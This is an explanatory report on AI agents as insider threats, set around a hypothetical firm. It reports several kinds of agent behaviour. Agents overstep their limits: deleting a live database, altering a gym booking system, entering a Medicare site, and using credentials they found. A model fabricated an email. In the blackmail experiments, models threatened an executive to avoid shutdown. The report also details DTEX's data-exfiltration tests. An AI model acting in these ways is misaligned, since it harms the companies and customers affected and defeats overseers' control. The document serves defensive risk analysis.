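Someone who wants to steal customer data normally has to know which system holds it and how to search that system. An employee with a connected AI assistant can ask it for the data without knowing either, according to *The Insider With an AI Accomplice* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Abnormal AI.

Suppose a support worker at Pellworth is about to join a competitor and wants a list of the 500 customers with the largest discounts whose contracts end next quarter. She usually opens 60 records a day, so opening all 500 would take more than eight working days, and she would first have to find out which customers they were. She can instead ask the agent for the list in the chat window. If a chat answer can hold 200 contacts, as a ticket reply can, she would need only three answers. The agent searches with the service account, so her own permissions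 don't limit what it finds.

In June 2026, CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* described tests of this kind by DTEX, which sells insider-monitoring software. DTEX used Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, with Dispatch, a feature that lets an employee instruct the agent from a phone. The agent could reach Salesforce, Outlook, SharePoint and any file the employee could open on the computer.

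DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes two tests step by step. In one, Cowork opened Salesforce in a browser where the employee was already logged in, had Agentforce summarize the deals the company was at risk of losing, and pasted the summary into a draft email. This took 24 minutes. In the other, Cowork packed selected files into an archive and sent it to Anthropic's file service, which took 10 minutes. Neither test exploited a software flaw, so patching would not have prevented them.

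The tests stopped short of theft, because nobody sent the draft email and the archive went to the agent's own supplier. DTEX published no comparison with a person doing the same work by hand, and a salesperson who knows Salesforce could probably copy a list of deals into an email in less than 24 minutes. Alex Desmond of DTEX told CyberScoop that such preparation took a couple of hours six months earlier, but he was comparing agents and attackers in general, not repeating the same test. The agent's clearest advantage is that it needs less skill and attention from the person using it. One plain instruction was enough in each test, and that person didn't have to be at the desk.

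This helps new employees more than a salesperson with ten years at the company, who already knows where the contracts are. CyberScoop mentions North Korean workers who get jobs at Western technology firms under cover and may be looking for such documents. They have legitimate access from the first day, and an agent would spare them weeks of learning where things are.

DTEX's monitoring software could not capture the instructions because the tester gave them on a phone it did not cover. CyberScoop notes that without a record of the prompts, a company may be unable to tell afterwards whether an employee asked for the data, the agent took it unprompted, or hidden instructions were responsible. Pellworth's table lists these causes in separate columns, and each calls for a different response.

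AI can also help an insider without having access to the company's systems. In May 2026, a US jury convicted one of two brothers over the deletion of federal databases, which followed their dismissal by a hosting company. According to CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026), the case involved a request to an AI tool for help covering up the deletion. Anyone can send a request like that to a public chatbot, so restricting the company's own agent would not have prevented it.

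### Whether the agent refuses

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce's research division, tested whether agents recognize and decline improper requests, as Pellworth might hope its agent would. The study used two Salesforce accounts filled with invented but realistic data, 29,101 records for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. Most of the benchmark's 4,280 queries are ordinary sales and customer service work. The other 480 ask for confidential information: another customer's details, internal performance figures, or company knowledge such as unpublished pricing. The agent should refuse all 480, and a separate language model judged whether it did.

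For the business-to-business company, the researchers reported the refusal rates of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, released between 2024 and spring 2025. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of the confidential queries. OpenAI's o1 refused 0.4%, or one query in 240.

The researchers then added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. In single exchanges, refusal rates rose to between 1.7% and 62.9%, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini, one of the weakest models at the actual work, had the highest rate. In longer conversations its rate fell to 47.9%, and most of the other models also refused less often.

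The instruction often lowered the agents' task performance. In single exchanges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on two customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, but several models lost less than one percentage point and Llama 4 Maverick improved. More seriously, every model still answered more than a third of the requests it should have refused.

These models are now one and a half to two and a half years old, and current ones may well refuse more often. But part of the result does not depend on the model. The queries for internal figures are the benchmark's own sales tasks, which Huang and colleagues count as confidential when an outsider asks. The agent should tell an employee how long deals take to close, but not a customer. A model cannot make that distinction without information about who is asking and what that person may see. At Pellworth, the agent receives tickets and chat questions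 through the same service account, so it would have to infer this from the text.

### What the agent collects along the way

An agent may also read confidential data that nobody asked for. In the help-desk example, the prompt included the account manager's notes, which the agent didn't need to reply about the invoice. The agent could have carelessly revealed them in that reply.

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents retrieve more data than a task requires when nobody is attacking them. They wrote 1,182 cases in 16 areas, including customer support and human resources. Before testing any model, they fixed the smallest set of data that each task required and checked that an agent could finish the task with only that. In one case, the agent needs two laboratory results for a patient. It can request only those two fields from the database, or the whole record,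 which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address.

The main measure is the content exposure rate,

CER = (number of cases in which unneeded sensitive data reached the agent) / (total number of cases).

An agent that refused every task would score a perfect zero, so the researchers also calculated the rate among completed tasks. That rate was slightly higher for all ten agents they tested.

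The exposure rate ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also tried adding a privacy instruction for five of the agents:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exposure rate | Exposure rate with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
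| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |

More than half of the exposure remained in every case. Agents that completed more tasks generally also collected more data they didn't need, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents. But GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with less than half its exposure rate, so over-collection isn't simply a result of completing more tasks. The newest models in the test date from late 2025.

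Confidentiality labels did not solve the problem either. In some cases, the sensitive data included a warning that it was confidential. When the researchers later asked about the data, five of the ten agents disclosed it at least three percentage points more often in those cases than in the others. Pellworth should not assume that labeling a document "confidential" will make its agent more careful with it.

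These percentages suggest that an agent will often take a whole record when the connector offers one, but they don't predict how often a real agent would over-collect, because the researchers built every case around a tempting piece of unneeded data. Nobody outside the company sees the data at that point, so over-collection isn't yet a loss in Pellworth's table. But it makes confusing the two customers named Maria Lopez more dangerous, because the agent would retrieve the wrong customer's record with all its notes.

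### What agents pass to one another

The same habit matters more when several agents share a task. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, in which one agent coordinates and another does part of the job. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, but the task requires only three. Any other sensitive field that appears in a message, shared memory or the final answer counts as a leak.

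In the half of the scenarios without an attack, sensitive data appeared in 26.6% of final answers, 46.4% of shared memories and 69.3% of messages between agents. The rates under attack were almost the same. For example, 66.3% of messages contained sensitive data under the stronger kind of attack. Most of the leakage therefore seems to come from how the agents normally work.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested a smaller sample of harmless scenarios on four popular software frameworks and found leaks in 28% to 35% of messages. They attribute the higher main figure to attacks, but this contradicts their own breakdown, which shows a rate of 69.3% without any attacks. The difference must have another cause, perhaps the choice of scenarios, and the true rate for a particular company could be far from either number.

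The models are also old. The tests ran between October 2025 and January 2026 but used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, which all date from 2024. Across all scenarios, including the attacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of messages and Mistral Large in 96.2%. Every model leaked more to the other agent than to the user.

The definition follows the legal principle of data minimization, under which an organization should use only the personal data it needs. It therefore counts oversharing between two parts of a company's software as a leak, though that is a strong word for it. For a threat model, the oversharing matters if the receiving agent can do something the sending agent can't. If Pellworth added a billing agent that writes to customers, and the support agent passed it complete records, the billing agent could send out account notes that it had no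 permission to look up. A reviewer who read only the support agent's replies would miss this. In 41.7% of all the runs, there was a leak in a message or the shared memory but none in the final answer.

### Mistakes that have already happened

At Meta, an agent's mistake led to an internal data exposure in March 2026. According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, an employee had posted a technical question on a discussion forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze the question, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee then followed the agent's advice, which made sensitive company and user data accessible for nearly two hours to staff who had no permission to see it, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled."

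The agent made two errors, posting without permission and giving bad advice, but a person made the change that exposed the data. Pellworth's inventory omits this path, since it covers only what the agent can do through its connectors. For example, an IT worker could ask the agent how to fix a broken link to a shared folder, and the agent could suggest opening the folder to everyone. The inventory would need an entry for advice on any subject where a wrong answer could expose data and the person asking has the permissions to act on that answer.

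In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) tried to count failures of this kind. They work at Cyera, the data security firm that studied excess permissions with Oso. They collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, the security press and online threads about software failures. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the collection, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases relevant to companies in which agents caused damage. In 188 of these, the agent directly harmed an organization with no outside attacker involved.

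The selection makes the figure of 188 hard to interpret. The report's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and that matches neither total. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. Several of their examples rest on one user's bug report, including an unapproved transfer of about $1,446 worth of cryptocurrency between a trader's own accounts. Another example is a leak of 3.7 million customer records from a chatbot run by Sears, an American retailer. According to the report, those records were in a publicly accessible database, an old kind of error that doesn't require an agent to do anything.

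Most of the damage also happened in systems unlike Pellworth's. The largest group is 65 deletions, the great majority by coding agents. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a credential problem in what should have been a test environment. It then deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy. Pellworth's agent cannot delete a database, but it could overwrite contacts one after another.

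Two smaller groups are more relevant to customer records: 22 exposures, including internal information posted to the wrong audience and a confidential email summarized for the wrong person, and 23 cases of what Halamish and Tokarev call silent integrity failure, such as invented records that passed for real ones. Both groups are probably undercounted. A missing database is easy to notice, but a company may never discover that its agent quoted the wrong customer's discount, and would have little reason to publish the error if it did.

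Halamish and Tokarev's collection shows that failures without an outside attacker happen in working companies, and that public reports of them have increased. They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More people were also looking for such stories by then, which may explain part of the rise.

Surveys give much higher figures. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, which found insider risk from AI agents at 95% of companies. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA, whose result was somewhat above the 53% in Zenity's survey. These figures count each company once, whether its agent opened one unnecessary file or erased a database, so they are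 a poor measure of the size of the problem.

### Assigned tasks done by unapproved means

Some 2026 incidents are hard to call mistakes because the agent achieved its goal. The Australian news service ABC reported one in August, and the Australian Signals Directorate repeated the report in a public notice. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

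The stakes in that case were low, but a support agent could do the same. Pellworth's agent can change the status of any ticket. If a customer pressed it for a faster answer, it might close someone else's ticket to move that customer's forward. Only the person whose ticket was closed would have reason to complain, and they would not know why it had closed.

A more serious case came to light in September 2026, when the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent was on a test run that involved research into public spending on medicines. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had reached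 patients' personal details. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) adds that some of the files were not public. Investigators had not yet established everything the agent did, and Albanese warned that it might have affected other government systems (*‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website*, The Queenslander, 2026).

Medicare had given the agent no access, so this was not an insider incident for Medicare. It still matters to a company like Pellworth, because the agent was doing ordinary research when it crossed a boundary that its operator had no right to cross. A company that lets an agent browse the web could be responsible for a break-in at another organization.

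The Australian Signals Directorate issued a notice about OpenAI in July, after models including GPT-5.6 Sol accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. OpenAI had given the models a benchmark that measures their maximum hacking ability. Such a test encourages intrusion, so the incident is weaker evidence about office agents than the Medicare case.

In each of these incidents, the agent pursued a goal that a person had chosen but used a method nobody had approved. Such cases do not fit clearly in either the column for mistakes or the column for an agent's own goals in Pellworth's table, so the company has to ask whether a correction would have stopped the agent. The gym assistant would have removed the other customer even with better information, so that case belongs with agents that pursue a goal the company did not set, even though the user wanted the gym class.

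### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence that an agent might act against the company that deploys it is *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that Lynch, Wright and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers the job of managing email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the agent is told to advance American industrial competitiveness. It then reads company emails showing that an executive plans to shut the agent down at 5 p.m. that day and is having an affair.

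Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect themselves or to use the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made this threat in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

To find out what caused this, the researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's assigned goal and whether the agent faced replacement. Either condition alone could lead many of the models to blackmail. When neither was present, no model blackmailed anyone. This is the most useful result for a threat model because it ties the behavior to circumstances that a company can partly control.

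In a separate scenario, the agent could leak confidential documents to an outsider whose aims matched its original goal. All 16 models leaked them at least some of the time when the company's direction had changed. An explicit instruction against such behavior reduced it but did not eliminate it, with one blackmail rate falling from 96% to 37%.

The scenario is easy to criticize as contrived. A real inbox contains thousands of irrelevant messages, but this one put the threat and the means of blackmail next to each other. The agent had few options besides accepting failure or doing harm. Anthropic acknowledged both points and said it knew of no such behavior in real use. A model might also have treated the scenario as a story in which it was supposed to use the secret.

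In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, against 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test. If the model had only been playing along, it should have resorted to blackmail more often when it concluded that it was in a test. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable guide to them. Pellworth can learn from these rates that models of that generation were capable of blackmail under pressure, but almost nothing about how often its own agent would try it.

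Newer models behave better in these scenarios, but it is harder to know why. In the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic reported almost none of this behavior, but also found that the model often said it was probably being tested. A model that recognizes the blackmail scenario as a test may behave well in it and differently elsewhere. Researchers have also used the scenario to try measures designed for human insiders.

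System cards from 2026 describe less dramatic behavior that is closer to office work. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, reports that the model at times went too far to finish a task. During use inside Anthropic, it found credentials that people had left accessible and used them without permission, including another user's GitHub access token. When a test asked it to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, reports that early versions of that model searched for credentials its operators had chosen not to provide. Anthropic has since replaced both models, but the gym and Medicare incidents later that year involved the same kind of behavior.

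These findings are relevant to a cell that Pellworth ruled out, in which the agent harvests keys for its own purposes. They suggest that a model stuck on a task may use whatever credentials it finds. If a developer gave Pellworth's agent a tool for running code, perhaps to make charts for the sales team, the agent might log in with a password from an internal document just to finish a chart.

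## Comparing the agent with a human insider

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have studied how employees misuse their access since 2001, and governments and companies have built programs on such research. Some of the same methods apply almost unchanged to an agent that can do the same harm as an employee, but others depend on things an agent doesn't have, such as a salary or a past.

### Three frameworks written for people

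CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed advice, with 22 practices ranging from background checks to backups. Earlier editions were about how to "mitigate insider threats". The new title reflects the view that no organization has the resources to prevent every incident, so it has to choose which assets to protect. The practices draw on CERT's collection of cases, all of which ended with a court convicting the perpetrator or finding them liable. No agent can appear in such a collection, so applying the advice to agents is an extrapolation.

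US agencies that handle classified information must meet 26 minimum standards in six groups: a responsible senior official, program staff, employee training, access to information, monitoring of networks, and analysis and response. The Obama administration introduced them in its *Memorandum on the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), which describes their purpose as dealing with "actions by employees" who may threaten national security.

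The third framework explains how an employee comes to do harm. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, reviewed cases of espionage, sabotage and violence and found four elements that tend to occur in this order:

1. **Personal predispositions.** The employee has, for example, a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
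2. **Stressors.** Something puts the employee under pressure, such as a death in the family, debt or a poor performance review.
3. **Concerning behavior.** Colleagues notice arguments, lateness or security violations.
4. **Problematic organizational response.** Managers ignore the signs, or react so harshly that they make matters worse.

The risk of a hostile act increases as these four conditions accumulate. Very few employees ever meet all of them, and a good intervention can stop someone from moving closer to such an act.

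Shaw and Sellers cite studies in support of the model. In one, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before they gave a foreign government controlled or classified information. But these studies cover only people who did harm, so they don't show how common the same problems are among harmless colleagues.

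Gardner and colleagues give an example of why this matters. An earlier CERT study found that 30% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had an arrest history. The value of such a sign depends on how common it is among everyone else:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | insider) / P(sign | everyone else)

A 2011 study found that 30% of US adults had been arrested by age 23. With those figures the ratio is 0.30/0.30 = 1, so an arrest record has no predictive value. The critical path may still describe well how trouble develops, but it is a weak tool for predicting which employee will cause it.

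### Which parts apply to an agent

| Part | Does it apply? | Pellworth's version |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | In altered form | Test the agent before use and after every change |
| Motive | Only to an agent with its own goal, in altered form | Avoid giving it conflicting goals |
| Deterrence | No | Deter the people who use it |
| Warning signs | In altered form | Look at tickets and queries instead of conduct |
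| Least privilege | Unchanged | Grant only what the task requires |
| Separation of duties | In altered form | Use a person or a fixed rule as the second check |
| Monitoring | In altered form | Record what the agent read as well as what it did |
| Dismissal | Only the removal of access | Revoke tokens and delete planted text |

### Screening and motive

Gardner and colleagues recommend at least a criminal and credit check on every recruit. In one of their cases, a network administrator had lied about a certification and concealed a violent criminal history. After his employer dismissed him, he logged in through accounts he had created in his superiors' names and disabled a server.

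Employers use background checks to predict how someone will behave. An agent has no criminal record to check, but Pellworth can test its behavior more directly. The agent could answer 1,000 practice tickets, a third of a normal week's volume, before it writes to any customer. Some of the tickets could contain hidden instructions. An employer could not test a job applicant this way. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial testing, in circumstances specific to the agent's job.

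An agent's test results go out of date faster than an employee's background check, because a new model version, a revised prompt or an added connector can quickly change the agent's behavior. A model that recognizes a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did, may also behave better during the test than in deployment.

Pellworth shouldn't rely only on the model developer's own safety tests either. CERT's cases include a contractor who stole confidential data on millions of a client's customers. The contractor's company had told the client that it had done a background check, but a real one would have revealed the contractor's history of illegally accessing computers. A developer's safety report is more informative than that assurance, but the developer didn't test the model with Pellworth's connectors and records.

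Motive matters in the critical path because it explains why a loyal employee turns against an employer. For four of Pellworth's five sources of harm, the agent needs no motive of its own, because either someone else has the motive or the harm is a mistake.

The exception is an agent that pursues a goal the company did not set. The stressors that affect human insiders, such as debt or a drinking problem, have rough counterparts for such an agent. In the blackmail experiments by Lynch and colleagues, the counterparts were a conflict between the agent's goals and the company's, and the threat of being replaced. Pellworth can try to avoid both without deciding whether a model can have a motive.

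### Deterrence and warning signs

According to deterrence theory, people obey rules because they fear getting caught and punished. An employee who steals the customer list may lose their job, their professional reputation and possibly their freedom. An agent has no career to lose, and the blackmail experiments suggest that threatening to replace it if it breaks a rule might backfire.

Deterrence still works on the people who use the agent. The support worker who wants a list of customers with large discounts could lose her job and a good reference if the logs show that she asked for it. She has much less to fear if they record only the service account.

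Gardner and colleagues also recommend positive incentives, on the theory that employees who feel their employer supports them are less likely to turn against it. In their survey of insider-risk practitioners, organizations with more supportive reputations among staff had less computer misuse. The survey had only 23 responses, however, and misuse could also make an employer less supportive. An organization could give an agent a formal way to raise grievances, which the guide also recommends, but fair pay and praise have no obvious equivalent for an agent.

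The warning signs used to spot human insiders don't transfer well to AI agents. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists personnel records that help explain an employee's unusual behavior, including lateness complaints, payroll garnishments, and substance abuse and mental health records, but Pellworth has no such records for its agent.

An employee's problems often develop over months, and other people may know about them. Shaw and Sellers cite research on insider attacks in the financial sector that found that someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. An agent, by contrast, can answer one ticket correctly, follow a hidden instruction in the next, and answer the one after that correctly, with no gradual decline for a supervisor to notice.

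Any early signs are more likely to come from the attacker. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack, so failed requests to the agent's tools may reveal it earlier. For Pellworth, a run of odd tickets may therefore be more informative than the agent's past conduct.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege means giving people access only to what they need for their jobs. It applies unchanged to agents because it limits the damage whether the cause is a thief, a hidden instruction or a mistake. Agents accumulate connectors much as employees accumulate permissions. Gardner and colleagues warn that employees tend to do this when they change jobs, because employers grant the new access without removing the old.

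Companies can apply the principle of least privilege more strictly to an agent than to a person. A support worker has to be able to open any customer's record, because any customer may call and nobody could reset her permissions before each call. Software can give an agent access to one customer's record and withdraw that access when the ticket closes.

Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, a bank may require two officials to sign a large check. The method relies on accomplices being hard to find, and it sometimes fails. Gardner and colleagues describe a clerk at a department of motor vehicles who worked with three accomplices to issue more than 1,000 fraudulent driver's licenses over more than five years, charging $800 to $1,600 each. Still, the clerk had to find people willing to take part, and any of them could have reported the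 scheme.

Two agents don't present that obstacle. In AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration, text in a ticket was enough to make one agent recruit another. A second agent that only reviews the first one's work may also be less useful than it appears:

P(both miss an attack) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

If each reviewer misses 5% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, 0.25% of attacks will get past both. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the same model reading the same ticket, it may miss nearly everything the first missed, and close to 5% would still get past both. The second check at Pellworth should therefore be a person or a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any reply containing another customer's email address.

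### Monitoring and dismissal

The US standards define user activity monitoring as the ability to record the actions of "an individual" on any device that accesses government information. Agencies must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and keep copies of files. An agent that works through connectors has no keyboard or screen, so the equivalent is a record of its prompts, its requests to other systems and the results.

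The National Insider Threat Task Force warns that ordinary audit logs are not an adequate substitute for this kind of monitoring, which also captures content. They are inadequate for agents too, because a CRM log may show that the agent opened a customer's record but not the sentence in a ticket that prompted it to do so.

Monitoring an agent also avoids one of the usual drawbacks of monitoring employees. Gardner and colleagues worry that close surveillance makes employees feel that "big brother" is watching and lowers morale. Pellworth doesn't have to worry about an agent's morale, but the agent's prompts contain employees' questions and customers' messages, so recording everything still raises privacy problems.

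The definition of unusual behavior also has to change for an agent. In another CERT case, a senior analyst at a financial institution came to the office every Sunday and downloaded 20,000 mortgage applicants' records. He sold more than two million records over two years. His employer had noticed the weekend visits but thought he was hardworking.

Pellworth's agent answers tickets every night, so its working hours would not help detect misuse. The number of records it opens would be more useful. If each ticket requires one customer record, the agent should open about 430 a day, and 20,000 in a day would be nearly 50 times the expected number.

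Dismissing a human insider can provoke the harm it is meant to prevent. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure information systems. They also describe a former chief information officer who hacked his old company several years after it dismissed him. He blamed the abrupt and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

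Much of the advice on departures is about treating people with respect, which serves no purpose for software that is no longer running. The advice on removing access applies unchanged. Gardner and colleagues describe a dismissed IT director who used his old administrator account about a month later to delete roughly 1,000 files. If Pellworth switched off its agent but left the service account's token valid, anyone who stole the token could still use it. The guide's advice to review at least 30 days of a departing employee's activity, and 90 if possible, also makes sense for an agent that Pellworth retires after an incident.

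Unlike dismissing an employee, switching off an agent may leave the original problem in place. A replacement built on the same model will have the same weaknesses. If an attacker planted an instruction in a customer record, the new agent can still read it.

### Speed, identical copies and steering by text

An insider-threat program normally deals with people who, in the words of ISACA's post, "work relatively predictable hours" and can explain what they did. People are also much slower than agents. An agent opening one record a second could open all 400,000 of Pellworth's contacts in less than five days, while the support worker would need 27 years.

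Pellworth could let its support staff open any record partly because no one could work fast enough to open very many. That slowness was a safeguard, although nobody wrote it into a policy. If Pellworth gives the agent the same permission, it loses that safeguard and has to replace it with an explicit limit on how many records the agent can open.

Agents also differ from people in how alike they are. Suppose Pellworth had 50 support workers and a fraudulent message would fool each of them with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. It would fool 2.5 workers on average, with a standard deviation of

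√(50 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 1.5.

Now suppose that 50 copies of one agent do the work instead, and there is a 5% chance that the message works on the underlying model. If all the copies react in the same way, the average is still 2.5, but the standard deviation is

50 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 10.9.

The message usually fools none of them but occasionally fools all 50. Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, because a model's output can vary for the same input. The similarity also helps Pellworth, which can correct every copy at once but would have to train 50 people separately.

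Other companies that use the same model may share the weakness. David C fears that prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. That wave peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without adequate protection.

Attackers can steer both people and agents with text, but they have to be more careful with people. An employee who receives a strange request may ask a colleague about it or remember a similar one from last week. An agent that starts each ticket with a fresh prompt doesn't remember earlier attempts, so an attacker can keep rewording the same attack without the repetition making the agent suspicious.

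### Trying human measures on agents

Francesca Gomez tested the comparison directly in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Gomez took the blackmail scenario from Lynch and colleagues and added measures based on the critical path and on situational crime prevention, an approach from criminology that tries to make a crime harder or less tempting instead of changing the offender. The study covered ten models and 66,600 runs.

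Without added measures, the models resorted to blackmail in 38.73% of runs, averaged across all models and conditions. The main measure reduced this rate to 1.21% by giving the agent a channel to report its problem to someone outside the immediate conflict, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review. Adding emailed compliance bulletins lowered it to 0.85%.

This large effect is consistent with the critical path model, in which an organization's response can change the outcome. It also supports the criticism that the original scenario gave the agent too few options. The high rates in those experiments may be due as much to the lack of alternatives as to the models.

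One result fits the human model less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used the executive's affair as leverage even without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy, which no model had done in the original experiments. If some models do harm without any apparent stressor, removing stressors won't be enough. In Gomez's tests, however, the reporting channel eliminated this behavior.

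The study used one fictional scenario and models from 2025, so its percentages can't be used to predict how often Pellworth's agent would misbehave. The measure also addresses only one of the five sources of harm. It gives an agent under pressure a better option, but a thief with a stolen token doesn't need the agent, and an agent that has mistaken a hidden instruction for its task has no reason to report a problem.

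A reporting channel is still worth adding because it takes little effort. Pellworth would need someone to review the reports, including those filed overnight, and the agent would have to stop work on the ticket until that person replied.

### Whether to call the agent an insider

In a June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. A model with privileged access can leak, sabotage or steal, or do harm by mistake. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, similarly argues that AI insiders could in principle do anything human insiders do, from fraud to espionage.

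Pistillo and colleagues also found that most government policies on insider risk refer to "a person" or to personnel. An agent may therefore fall outside the vetting and monitoring rules that apply to employees. They suggest that this gap could make AI models a greater risk than people. The wording of the 2012 memorandum and the definition of user activity monitoring support their reading of the policies.

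The paper's argument is convincing about the harm but less so about prevention, since deterrence doesn't work on an agent and most of the other methods need changes. The paper acknowledges that a model that misbehaves in experiments won't necessarily do so in use. Its conclusion goes too far in describing the models themselves, and not just the risk, as indistinguishable from human personnel.

A company that took this view would bring agents into its insider-risk program. It would test them for misuse of access, monitor them continuously and be ready to block their actions. It would also write down in advance which behaviors would lead it to revoke an agent's access.

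David C's argument about prompt injection doesn't discuss the word "insider", but it leads to a different diagnosis. If a model is an inherently confusable deputy, the fault lies with whoever designed a system that lets a stranger's text direct its tools. Whether the agent is trustworthy would be the wrong question. The better protection is software outside the model that restricts what the agent can do, regardless of what it has read.

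He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While Pellworth's agent was reading a customer's ticket, it could do only what that customer was allowed to do. It could look up the customer's invoice but not search internal documents. David C suggests that if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

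Others doubt that the risk is new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On this view, a company should first correct its employees' excess permissions, because an agent with delegated access will have them too. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise’s Most Dangerous Insider* also describes the threat as a magnified version of a familiar one. But it recommends extending the principles for human insiders to "digital employees", which in practice is close to what Pistillo and colleagues want.

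The inheritance argument explains oversharing well, but it doesn't fully explain Pellworth's problem, because the agent's service account can read more than most employees can. It also leaves out steering by text. An employee with the same permissions as an agent wouldn't normally carry out an order written in white letters at the bottom of a supplier's price list.

Each view fits some sources of harm better than others:

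| Source of harm | View that fits best | What Pellworth would do first |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Confused deputy | Reduce the agent's permissions while it reads a ticket |
| Stolen credentials | Existing access problem | Narrow the service account and shorten the life of its tokens |
| Employee or customer misuse | Existing access problem; confused deputy where the service account exceeds the user's rights | Search with the permissions of the person asking |
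| Agent's mistake | Insider, of the careless kind | Test it with similar names and limit lookups to the sender's record |
| Agent's own goal | Insider | Test it under pressure and provide a reporting channel |

The views disagree more about what to do first than about what to do. If Pellworth could do only one project this year, the best choice would be to limit the agent's permissions to those of the person it is serving. That would block the planted-ticket attack, keep the agent from confusing the two customers named Maria Lopez, and give an agent with its own goal much less access. It would also reduce what a thief could take, provided Pellworth removed the broad permissions from the service account itself rather than just telling the agent not to use them.

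The label has more effect on who takes responsibility. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to plan an insider-threat program with representatives from security, counterintelligence, law enforcement, human resources and several other offices. Most of these offices know about employees, but only the technical ones are likely to know how an agent's connectors work. If Pellworth made such a group responsible for its agent without including the developers, the group might monitor the agent closely but never change its permissions. If Pellworth treated the agent purely as a design problem, the developers might fix the connectors but overlook the support worker who is about to join a competitor.

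Pellworth can avoid both outcomes by making one person accountable for the agent and giving that person authority over its permissions. To close the gap that Pistillo and colleagues identified, it can also change "any person with authorized access" in its insider policy to "any person or software with authorized access".

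## Estimating how likely and how large a loss is

Thirty-two cells remain in Pellworth's table, and the company can't work on all of them at once. To choose an order, it needs a rough idea of what each could cost in a year. For planted text, the estimate has four parts:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × success rate × records per success × cost per record

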